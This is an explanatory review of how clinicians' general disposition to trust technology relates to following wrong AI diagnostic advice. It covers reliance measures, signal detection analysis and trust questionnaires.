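# Propensity to Trust Technology and Clinicians' Susceptibility to Wrong AI Advice

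## Disposition, trust and reliance: what the terms mean and how reliance is measured

Propensity to trust technology is a person's general and fairly stable readiness to trust technology, formed before they use any particular system. Researchers who study how people work with machines treat it as a personality trait. It matters in medicine because some doctors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make diagnoses, and the AI is sometimes wrong.

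A dermatologist looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and judges it probably malignant. An AI program then rates it probably benign, and she must decide whether to change her judgment. Switching would correct her mistake if the program is right but miss a cancer if it is wrong, and she cannot be sure which is the case. The question is whether people who generally trust technology decide differently. They might follow the program more often regardless of whether it is right, or more often only when it is right, and the difference matters a lot for patients.

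A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician medical knowledge, patient data or a suggested diagnosis to help with a decision. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, give ethical and legal reasons why the clinician keeps the final decision. A further, practical reason is that the software makes errors, for instance on patients unlike those in its training data.

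### A trait, an attitude and a behaviour

Saying that someone "trusts the computer" can describe a disposition, an attitude or a behaviour, so research on the subject needs a separate term for each. The disposition to trust is a trait and concerns technology in general. Trust is an attitude to one system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour, defined as how far a person's decisions follow the system's advice, and experimenters can measure it directly from those decisions.

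The standard definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people use automated systems well or badly. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Uncertainty is essential because a dermatologist who could already see the biopsy result would not need to trust a diagnostic program.

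Lee and See define trust as an attitude, following a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Other researchers treat trust as an intention, the next step in that scheme. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition from organisational research, in which trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party. The choice of definition affects what a study can find. If a trust questionnaire asks people whether they are willing to follow the system, a correlation between their answers and their reliance may show little more than that people do what they intend. Lee and See add that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour risks crediting it with the effects of other things, such as workload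 or self-confidence.

A person's disposition, trust and reliance often do not match. Imagine a dermatologist who is sceptical of technology in general and of the AI program she uses. At the end of a long clinic, she accepts its reading because she does not have ten minutes for a second look. Her disposition to trust technology and her trust in the program are both low, but she relies on it completely. Schlicker and colleagues point out that time pressure or a wish to conform can produce behaviour that only looks like trust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that the advice is still the best option available. A doctor may also trust a system but still do the work herself because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

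In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. The scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so they would be a poor guide to what any one person will do. They also do not show whether the person followed the right recommendations.

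### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

The usual model, by Hoff and Bashir, divides trust in automation into three layers. *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020) summarises dispositional trust as a person's tendency to be willing to be vulnerable to automation, situational trust as that willingness in a specific context, and learned trust as the attitude a person forms from past or present experience of the system. Propensity to trust technology belongs in the dispositional layer. The dermatologist takes it with her from one hospital to the next, while her situational trust may drop when a lesion looks dangerous and her learned trust changes as she watches the program get cases right or wrong. A questionnaire about "the system" at the end of a session probably measures some of all three.

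A person's disposition to trust is only fairly stable. Lee and See cite a scale of trust in other people on which scores taken seven months apart correlated at 0.56.

According to Hoff and Bashir, the disposition has most influence before a person has used the system. Gibson and colleagues cite earlier research that supports this, in which the disposition influenced how trustworthy people found an automated system before they used it, but not after long exposure. The disposition is therefore most likely to show an effect in an experiment that gives clinicians a single session with an unfamiliar system. The result may not apply to a clinician who has worked with the same system for two years.

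### Overreliance and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. Lee and See give an industrial example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

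Trust can match a system's quality without producing appropriate reliance. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Suppose a program is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a dermatologist trusts it to be right that often. Her trust is well calibrated, but she cannot use it to identify the 20 wrong readings.

Whether a clinician could ever tell that the program is wrong depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have no pattern. If all the errors were random, her best policy would be to follow the program every time if it is more accurate than she is on average, and never if it is less accurate. With a more accurate program, she would then accept every piece of wrong advice and still make fewer mistakes than she would alone, so a case of overreliance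 does not prove carelessness. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for a stricter standard, which requires the person with the AI to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The case-by-case meaning is more useful for studying who follows wrong advice.

### Weight of advice

To measure reliance, most experimenters use a two-step procedure. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a second answer. Where the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance between first answer and advice that the person moves:

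weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the dermatologist rates the lesion on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). Her first answer is 70, the program's advice is 20, and her second answer is 60. The weight of advice is (60 − 70) / (20 − 70) = −10 / −50 = 0.2, so she has moved a fifth of the way toward the advice. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at 70 and 1 if she had moved to 20. A move away from the advice, to 75, would give −0.1, and a move beyond it, to 10, would give 1.2.

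The formula divides by zero if the first answer equals the advice. In one of the studies in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, this happened in 0.67 per cent of observations, which the researchers treated as missing. A further 2.67 per cent gave values below 0 or above 1, which they changed to the nearer limit. Küper and colleagues set the limits at −1 and 1 instead, which preserves the difference between ignoring advice and moving away from it. Small changes in an answer can also produce large values when the advice is close to the first answer. If the program had shown 72, a change from 70 to 71 would count as 0.5, more than twice the weight of the ten-point move above.

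People tend to move less than halfway towards advice, whoever gives it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32 per cent of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality. A low weight of advice in an AI experiment therefore does not necessarily indicate hostility to machines.

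The same average weight can also result from quite different behaviour. It is 0.2 if ten dermatologists each move a fifth of the way towards the advice, but also if two adopt it completely and eight ignore it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using a model that separates declining, adopting and compromising. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but studies and individuals varied a great deal, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised. The difference matters in medicine because it can determine whether a diagnosis changes. If the line between benign and malignant is at 50, a dermatologist who moves from 70 to 20 changes her diagnosis, while a move from 70 to 60 leaves it the same.

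The formula is the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Researchers should calculate the weight separately for right and wrong advice, but they need to count decisions to find out how often the advice turned a wrong decision right or a right one wrong.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this purpose. They start from the eight combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and right or wrong final answer, then exclude the four in which the first answer and the advice agree. If a dermatologist and a program both call a lesion benign and she keeps that answer, her answers don't show whether she relied on the program or on herself. In the remaining four, either the first answer is right and the advice is wrong, or the reverse.

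Relative AI reliance covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share of these in which the person switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share of these in which the person kept the right answer. Here are invented results for one dermatologist, with ten cases of each sort:

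| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer | Kept the first answer | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 | 4 (underreliance) | Relative AI reliance = 6/10 = 0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 (overreliance) | 7 | Relative self-reliance = 7/10 = 0.7 |

Neither score means much alone. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, while someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. A person who switches to the AI's answer in 30 per cent of disagreements, whether or not the advice is right, will score about 0.3 and 0.7. The two scores add up to about 1 for anyone who switches at the same rate for right and wrong advice. The invented dermatologist's scores add up to 1.3 because she switched twice as often when the advice was right as when it was wrong.

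Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. The group that saw the advice without explanations gave up a wrong answer for right advice in 29.6 per cent of cases (relative AI reliance) and kept a right answer despite wrong advice in 71.9 per cent (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 28.1 per cent of cases, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9 per cent as a sign that people could pick out wrong advice, but it looks more like a general reluctance to switch. The comparison is rough because the two switching rates come from different sets of cases.

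If a readiness to trust technology only makes people switch to the AI's advice more often, relative AI reliance will rise and relative self-reliance will fall by a similar amount. But if it makes people better judges of advice, relative AI reliance can rise without a fall in relative self-reliance.

Experiments on explanations show how a single measure can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A researcher using only the first measure would have reported an improvement. Combining responses to right and wrong advice into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1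 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance.

Published rates of overreliance are not always comparable either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments; 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 reported relative self-reliance. Under an older convention, a person who starts out wrong, receives wrong advice and stays wrong counts as overreliant. Schemmer and colleagues exclude that case. Their reason is sound, but in medicine the exclusion can miss a harm, because a program that confirms a mistaken diagnosis may stop a doctor from looking further.

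The two-step procedure, used in 20 of the 22 experiments, has the advantage of recording what people thought before they saw the advice, but it may also affect the result. People tend to stay too close to an answer they have already given. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this effect, known as anchoring, among the reasons people give advice too little weight. A clinician who sees the image and the AI's reading together has not already given an answer. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how far clinicians follow AI advice, including wrong advice, in ordinary practice.

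## What trust theory predicts: more gullible or more discerning

Theories of trust support two different predictions about clinicians who readily trust technology. The obvious one is that they are more gullible and accept more advice, both right and wrong. The other, which comes from research on trust between people, is that they are more discerning. Some of that research found that trusting people are better than suspicious ones at noticing who is untrustworthy. If that skill carries over to machines, these clinicians might follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice than their sceptical colleagues.

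Most people would expect trusting people to be more gullible. In *Trust and Social Intelligence* (2011), Yamagishi asked hundreds of Japanese students about the proverb that it is best to regard everyone as a thief, and 66 per cent thought people who believe it are smarter than people who expect to meet no devils in life. In *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Carter and Weber asked 46 business students which of two equally capable managers should interview job applicants after several applicants had been dishonest. Thirty-nine chose the suspicious manager over the trusting one.

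### A lower threshold or better discrimination

We can distinguish the two predictions precisely using signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a dermatologist and a program disagree about whether a lesion is benign or malignant, and she must accept or reject the program's answer. Right advice tends to seem sounder to her than wrong advice, but not always. The model represents how sound each kind of advice seems as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and assumes that she accepts any advice that seems sounder than a certain threshold.

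Her discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means that she leans towards accepting. Both follow from her acceptance rates:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right advice accepted) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]

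Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.842.

If she accepts 80 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, her d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or about 1.37. A more trusting colleague has the same d′ but a lower threshold, and accepts 90 per cent of right advice. Since z(0.9) is 1.282, his z for wrong advice is 1.282 − 1.366 = −0.084, so he accepts 47 per cent of it. With d′ fixed, he can't accept more right advice without also accepting more wrong advice. Another colleague, with better discrimination, might accept 90 per cent of right advice and only 20 per cent of wrong advice. The last two columns of the table show how many final diagnoses each clinician would get right in 100 disagreements.

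| Clinician | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d′ | c | Correct diagnoses, program right in 80 of 100 | Correct diagnoses, program right in 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 78 | 75 |
| Lower threshold | 90% | 47% | 1.37 | −0.60 | 83 | 72 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 88 | 85 |

Gullibility in this sense can benefit patients. When the program is right in 80 disagreements out of 100, the clinician with the lower threshold accepts eight more pieces of right advice than the first clinician and about three more of wrong advice, so he makes more correct decisions overall. He does worse only when wrong advice is common. An experiment in which half the advice is wrong therefore makes a trusting disposition look more harmful than it would be in a clinic with a good program.

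Raw percentages can hide which of the two changes has happened. In the table, lowering the threshold raises acceptance of right advice by 10 points and of wrong advice by 17, which looks like a loss of judgment although d′ has not changed. The opposite mistake is possible with people who rarely follow advice. If someone who accepts 30 per cent of right advice and 5 per cent of wrong advice lowers her threshold by half a standard deviation, she will accept about 49 and 13 per cent. A researcher who compared only the gains, 19 points on right advice and 8 on wrong, would wrongly conclude that she had become more discerning.

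### Trusting people as judges of other people

The case for discernment starts with the psychologist Julian Rotter, who treated trust in other people as a lasting trait. Rotter (1980), in *Interpersonal trust, trustworthiness, and gullibility*, reviewed a series of studies and concluded that high trusters are no more gullible than low trusters. This conclusion depends partly on his definitions. He defined trust as believing others in the absence of clear-cut reasons to disbelieve them, and gullibility as naivety or foolishness, so a high truster who stops believing when a clear reason appears would hardly count as gullible. But a wrong reading from a diagnostic program seldom comes with a clear-cut reason to disbelieve it, and the definitions don't settle whether believing it is gullible. Rotter also found that high trusters more readily give others a second chance, which could lead a clinician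 to keep following a program that has just failed.

Evidence from Japan supports the claim that high trusters are more discerning, which is stronger than the claim that they are no more gullible. Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998), in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, ran two experiments in which people read stories about a character who was about to act in either a trustworthy or an untrustworthy way, and estimated how likely the trustworthy act was. Some readers first received information about the character. Without any information, high trusters gave higher estimates than low trusters. After negative information, high trusters' estimates fell more steeply than low trusters' did.

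A steep fall shows that a reader is sensitive to a warning, but not that the reader is accurate. A reader who drops from 80 per cent to 40 has moved further than one who drops from 50 to 40, but both end with the same opinion, and because the character is invented, there is no true answer to check it against. Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, also doubted that the original trust scale suited the purpose. Using a different measure, they found that low trusters reacted strongly to positive information and quickly became inclined to trust. Each group, then, seems to respond most to news that contradicts its expectations. If the same holds for AI, trusting clinicians would react most to a visible error and sceptical clinicians to a run of good readings, and neither group would be the better judge.

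Other experiments could check people's judgments against a true answer. They used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, although both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi (1997), in *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*, found that after a short face-to-face conversation, high trusters judged more accurately who could be trusted. *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence* (Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi, 1999) drew this and related experiments together into a theory. It argues that dealing with strangers is profitable but risky, so people who do it have reason to learn the signs of a cheat. In this account, that skill makes it safer for them to trust people in general. People without it are safer assuming that everyone will cheat them, and because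 they avoid strangers, they never acquire it.

This accuracy is modest. In three experiments reported in Yamagishi and Kosugi's *Cheater Detection in Social Exchange* (1999), classmates who had known each other for months did no better than chance at naming the defectors. High trusters were more accurate when the game was anonymous, but people with high social anxiety were more accurate when players knew who was who. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, gave 107 first-year students 500 yen each to keep or contribute to a group fund, then had them judge which members of their group had contributed at least half. The average student was right 55 per cent of the time, and trust correlated with accuracy at 0.22. Trusting students were better at recognising cooperators (0.21) but not non-cooperators (−0.04),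 and recognising non-cooperators is the skill that matters for a clinician facing wrong advice. Trust was linked to that skill only after Hashimoto and colleagues adjusted for each student's general readiness to call people cooperative, her personality scores and the make-up of her group.

Carter and Weber came closest to the signal detection test. They had 29 participants complete a six-item trust questionnaire and, some days later, watch videos of eight simulated job interviews. Four of the applicants were honest, and four had been instructed to tell at least three substantial lies. Each applicant could earn an extra 20 dollars by convincing an interviewer they believed was an expert in lie detection. Trust accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in d′ and had no significant relation to bias. High trusters caught more of the liars (r = 0.54), but their advantage with honest applicants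 was small and could easily be due to chance (r = 0.12). Low trusters were as confident in their judgments as high trusters.

This is what the discernment prediction requires, but 29 people and eight videos provide very little evidence. With only four liars to detect, a participant's detection rate could take just five values. The result for bias was not significant, but an effect can't be ruled out, because the test statistic implies that trust accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in bias. The main effect is also surprisingly large, given that people in general can barely tell lies from truths. Carter and Weber cite a meta-analysis in which people recognised 47 per cent of lies and mistook 39 per cent of truths for lies, a d′ of only 0.2.

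### Later tests of both predictions

Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, tried to replicate the lie-detection result in a preregistered study and found no relation between trust and accuracy. Summaries of their study differ on whether trust made people readier to believe others. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that trust predicted neither accuracy nor truth bias, the tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest. Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, write that trust was associated with more truth bias. By their account the study supports the gullibility prediction, while by FORRT's it supports neither prediction.

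Bertram and colleagues' own experiments also count against the idea that trusting people are more gullible. In three preregistered studies with about 680 people, they measured trust in one session and asked for judgments in a later one. The first study used 37 doubtful factual claims, such as one about whether alcohol lowers core body temperature. The second presented the same claims in speech bubbles attributed to earlier participants, and the third used ten witness statements from a mock trial. More trusting participants expected fewer people to lie to them, with correlations of about −0.5 in every study, but they accepted no more of the statements. The odds ratios for one extra point on the seven-point trust scale were 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00, where 1 means no effect.

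A disposition can therefore influence what people expect in general without detectably affecting their decisions in particular cases. It is uncertain how far this applies to clinicians, because little depended on the participants' answers and they were not weighing someone else's judgment against their own. Bertram and colleagues also chose statements that a pilot group had found about equally believable and unbelievable, so a discerning person had little basis for judging them.

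*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* reviews earlier work and reports that deliberately making people suspicious consistently reduces truth bias but has mixed effects on accuracy. In two of the studies it covers, suspicious participants caught more lies but also disbelieved more truths, as they would if they had raised their threshold for believing a statement. Temporary suspicion is not a trait, though, and people who have been wary all their lives may have learned something that an experimenter's brief warning can't teach.

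### From people to machines

Lee and See extended the discernment idea to automation, suggesting that high-trust people may be better able to adjust their trust to how capable the automation is. They drew on research on trust between people to try to explain why a questionnaire on complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation, did not clearly predict misuse of it. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people with high complacency scores unexpectedly detected more automation failures when the system's reliability was constant, 53.4 per cent against 18.7 per cent for people with low scores. Lee and See called their suggestion a possible explanation that "merits further investigation". They quote the detection rates without false alarm rates, so the difference could reflect a better ability to spot failures or a greater readiness to report them.

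Even if the hypothesis is true, it may not help a clinician catch a single wrong reading. Lee and See distinguish between the resolution of trust, or how finely it tracks differences in capability, and its temporal specificity, or how closely it follows changes from moment to moment. A clinician with good resolution would trust a strong program much more than a weak one, but she can reject a program's wrong readings only if her trust also varies from case to case. Researchers have since studied trust calibration in a baggage-screening task, but most of the older evidence Lee and See drew on concerns trust in other people.

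That evidence depends on cues that a computer program does not give. Carter and Weber's high trusters reported paying more attention to fidgeting (r = 0.43) and to voice and intonation (r = 0.61), both of which earlier research had linked to lying. People show such signs because they know they are lying and have something to lose. An image classifier that labels a melanoma benign does not know the label is wrong, and the label looks the same on the screen as a correct one. Lee and See add that automation has no intentions of its own, although it embodies its designers' purposes and people may attribute motives to it. They also note that a machine, unlike a human partner, is not aware of being trusted. In an experiment they describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator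 but was really the same controller. How trustworthy participants thought they looked to others affected their willingness to delegate to the supposed operator, but not to the machine.

The account of how trusting people acquire their skill also fits diagnostic software poorly, because it requires them to get more feedback than suspicious people do. In *Trust as a personal resource*, Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched 56 videotaped strangers and decided whether to entrust money to each. Participants at first underestimated how many were trustworthy. Those who learned the outcome only when they had handed over the money remained too pessimistic, while those who learned it every time corrected their estimate. A diagnostic program resembles the second condition in that its reading appears on the screen whether or not the clinician uses it. A sceptic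 can therefore compare its readings with biopsy results as easily as an enthusiast can. The enthusiast may even learn less, because if she accepts a wrong "benign" reading and orders no biopsy, the error may not come to light for months.

A dermatologist has other cues, such as the lesion, the patient's history and her knowledge of which conditions resemble one another. These could give her a far higher d′ than anyone achieves when detecting lies. But using them depends on medical skill, and it is not obvious why people who like technology would have more of it. The evidence on whether trusting people have greater general ability is mixed. Lee and See cite Rotter's finding that trust in people is unrelated to measures of intellect, whereas Fetchenhauer and colleagues cite a study of nearly 10,000 German pupils in which the less cynical did better at reasoning, reading and mathematics.

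A narrower version of the discernment prediction seems more plausible. Kikuchi and colleagues described high trusters as prudent people who attend carefully to signs of untrustworthiness. If people who trust technology attend to a program's output in the same way, they should be more discerning when the screen shows something informative, such as a confidence score that is lower for wrong readings. When it shows only a label, they should have no such advantage, and gullibility is the more likely result.

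### Data that would decide between them

An experiment could separate the predictions if it measured the disposition beforehand, recorded each clinician's own diagnosis, and then gave every clinician both right and wrong advice. The analysis would use the cases in which clinician and program disagree. Let T be a clinician's disposition score and let A be +½ for right advice and −½ for wrong advice. The signal detection model then becomes a regression:

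z(probability of accepting) = b₀ + b₁A + b₂T + b₃AT

In this equation d′ equals b₁ + b₃T, and c equals −(b₀ + b₂T). If trusting clinicians are more gullible, b₂ should be positive and b₃ zero, meaning that they have a lower threshold for following advice but are no better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. If they are more discerning, b₃ should be positive. Both coefficients could be positive, in which case trusting clinicians would follow more right advice, and whether they also followed more wrong advice would depend on the relative sizes of b₂ and b₃. If both were zero, propensity to trust would make no difference, as in Bertram and colleagues' studies.

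An experiment that uses only wrong advice cannot estimate b₃. The researchers would also need to measure how well each clinician diagnoses without help. Otherwise, a positive b₃ might only mean that the better dermatologists in the sample happened to trust technology more.

Discernment is hard to measure precisely from a few cases per clinician. For the clinician who accepts 80 per cent of right advice and 30 per cent of wrong advice, an estimate of d′ based on ten disagreements with right advice and ten with wrong would have a standard error of about 0.6. That is nearly as large as the 0.75 gap between ordinary and better discrimination in the table. A study with a few cases per person would therefore need many clinicians to detect a difference in discernment, and a null result from a small study would be weak evidence against one.

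## Questionnaires and surveys: how the disposition is measured and who has it

Experiments on propensity to trust technology use a questionnaire to score each clinician's disposition. Clinicians rate their agreement with a few general statements, usually from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the ratings. If the average reflects something other than disposition, such as past experience with computers, a link between high scores and following AI advice would need a different explanation.

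Küper and colleagues gave their dermatologists a six-item scale that Jessup and colleagues published in 2019. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, used items about machines. McKnight, Carter and Clay (2009), in *Trust in Technology*, adapted ideas from research on trust in people. Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024), in *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, built the newest of the four scales, the PTT-A, from the items of older questionnaires.

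| Scale | Sample item | What the item describes |
|---|---|---|
| Jessup and colleagues | "Technology is reliable" | Technology |
| Merritt and colleagues | "My tendency to trust machines is high" | The respondent |
| McKnight and colleagues | "I usually trust a technology until it gives me a reason not to" | The respondent's policy |
| PTT-A | "Automated technological systems are very capable" | Technology |

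These items measure different things, since someone with enough data on breakdowns could check whether technology is reliable, but only the respondent can say whether she tends to trust machines. McKnight and colleagues divide the disposition into two parts. Faith in general technology is the belief that technologies usually work. Trusting stance is the presumption that treating technology as reliable brings better results, whatever one believes about technology.

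### How researchers tested the scales

In the most thorough work, Scholz and colleagues collected 609 items from 52 trust questionnaires and found that only 315 fitted their definition of the disposition. Some of the others measured, for example, enjoyment of using a system. After further selection and rewriting, they gave 669 British adults 47 items on four topics: whether automated systems are competent, whether they are well-meaning, whether they have integrity, and whether the respondent takes a trusting stance. The final scale has 14 items and a short version has six. Scores on the short version correlated at 0.92 with the general factor from all 47 items, so researchers lose little information by using it.

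Participants felt unable to properly answer roughly a third of the items on a machine's good intentions and integrity. But their answers to those items followed much the same pattern as their other answers, and Scholz and colleagues kept the topic in the scale.

They also tried six items that asked directly about the tendency to trust, including one almost identical to the Merritt item in the table. The six did not fit a model in which they all measured one thing. This is a reason to be cautious about asking people directly how trusting they are, though it does not test Merritt's own scale. McKnight and colleagues' paper reported research in progress, setting out definitions and a plan for validating the measures.

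PTT-A scores predicted opinions about technology better than a matching scale of trust in people did. Participants watched videos, each under a minute long, of two robots that introduced themselves and showed how they moved. People with higher PTT-A scores found the robots more trustworthy and were more willing to use them.

The results for decisions were less specific to technology. Participants imagined having £10 and could send any of it to a partner, who would receive triple the amount and could return some. People with a greater disposition to trust technology sent more, but trust in people predicted the amounts about as well, whether the partner was a robot or a human stranger. The money was imaginary and the robot gave no advice, so the result is only indirect evidence of how clinicians respond to an AI's diagnosis.

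### Asking about technology, automation or AI

Item wording seems to affect how well a questionnaire predicts behaviour. In a test of the scale that Jessup and colleagues later published, 55 people completed the original items about "technology", the same items with "automated agent" in place of "technology", and an older questionnaire on complacency. They then played a betting game with a small humanoid robot. The "automated agent" version was more reliable than the original, and it was the only questionnaire that significantly predicted both how trustworthy people found the robot and how they bet.

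With 55 people, one questionnaire can easily reach significance while another just misses it, so the advantage of the specific wording is uncertain. If it is real, it may arise because people answer more consistently when they know what the question is about, and because the new wording is closer to the robot in the room. A question about that robot would presumably predict even better, but it would measure an attitude to one system rather than a general disposition. Küper and colleagues used the general wording, "Technology is reliable", which avoids mixing the disposition with attitudes to a particular system but may make it look less influential than it is.

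Replacing "automated" with "AI" raises a similar problem. *Trusting the Machine* (Karg, Jäger and Asprion, 2025) made this change to three items from a questionnaire by Körber. One of the original items is "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems" (HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025). The study gave no one the original wording, so it cannot show whether the change affected the answers. It also excluded students who had not used generative AI, so the scores may reflect opinions of chatbots the students already knew rather than a general disposition.

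Clinicians' answers change with the situation a question describes. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75 per cent of 57 acute-care clinicians said they would somewhat or strongly trust AI with stable ward patients, but only 44 per cent said so for critically ill patients in intensive care. The questions were about AI in medicine, not technology in general, but the results suggest that a clinician's answer to a broad question depends partly on which patients she has in mind.

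### A trait or a learned belief

Küper and colleagues call the disposition a fixed trait, while McKnight and colleagues describe it as a difference between people that can change. Scholz and colleagues take a position between the two, in which the disposition starts from a general readiness to trust other people and then changes with experience of technology.

The best evidence of stability comes from Scholz and colleagues, who retested participants on the PTT-A items after about a year. Scores were relatively stable, similar to those for agreeableness, a standard personality trait. But the second round took place in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT, so the study does not show whether scores held steady once chatbots came into everyday use.

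Stability also does not prove that a score reflects temperament. Two dermatologists may be equally trusting by nature, but one works in a clinic where the software rarely fails and the other has a records system that crashes every week. The first will probably agree that technology is reliable and the second will probably not. Each may repeat that answer a year later because their clinics have not changed.

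The difference affects how to interpret any link between these scores and following AI advice. If the first dermatologist follows a diagnostic program more often, she may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from years of good software. Her score could fall after a few months with a bad system, and a hospital could try to change it through training. A temperament would be harder to change, so the hospital would do better to design the software around it.

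The trusting stance items are about what a person does by default, not what she believes about technology. They still separate temperament from belief less well than they should, because people who thought technology was competent also tended to take a trusting stance. The four topics in the PTT-A items correlated with one another at a median of 0.78, and Scholz and colleagues advise against interpreting the topics separately. Researchers would have a better chance of separating belief from temperament if they measured the disposition before and after people used a system that often failed, because a belief based on experience should change more than temperament.

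Trust in technology also partly overlaps with trust in people. Scholz and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.45, so the two share about 20 per cent of their variation. If both are normally distributed, about 65 per cent of people in the top half for trust in people would also be in the top half for trust in technology, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Even if trusting people are better judges of others, many of them do not readily trust machines.

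### Who scores high

In Scholz and colleagues' British sample, people who were more disposed to trust technology tended to be more agreeable, extraverted and conscientious. They also tended to be more interested in technology and less inclined to pursue their own gain at other people's expense. Emotionality, which includes fearfulness and anxiety, was not significantly related to the disposition to trust technology.

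Karg and colleagues found different results among 97 business informatics students in Switzerland. More conscientious or more neurotic students had a lower propensity to trust AI. The five personality traits in the study together explained 15.2 per cent of the variation in scores, or 10.5 per cent after adjusting for the number of traits. Karg and colleagues suggest that conscientious people value dependability and may not find it in current AI systems.

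The two studies disagree about conscientiousness. Scholz and colleagues' British participants were 51 years old on average and answered questions about automated systems, while Karg and colleagues' students were about 22 and answered questions about AI. Karg and colleagues also used only three items per trait, and they removed eight students whose answers unusually influenced the results. Removing such answers can make a relationship look clearer than it is. Their analysis held the other traits constant and Scholz and colleagues' correlations did not, so the two results could differ in sign even in the same sample.

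Earlier research on personality and trust in AI systems was also inconsistent about conscientiousness. Among papers published from 2008 to 2021, three linked it to higher trust and two to lower trust. Agreeableness was linked to higher trust most often, in nine papers, followed by openness in eight. These counts leave out the many tests that found no significant relationship. The papers also mostly concern trust in a specific robot, vehicle or program, so they are weak evidence about who has the general disposition.

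The evidence on gender is inconclusive. Karg and colleagues found average scores of 2.92 for men and 2.82 for women on the five-point scale, a difference that chance could easily produce. They cite a meta-analysis in which men trusted AI more than women, and another study that found no such difference. They argue that low statistical power does not explain their result, but they had 105 students and had calculated that they needed 128 to detect a medium-sized difference. Their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 points higher for women to 0.36 points higher for men, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

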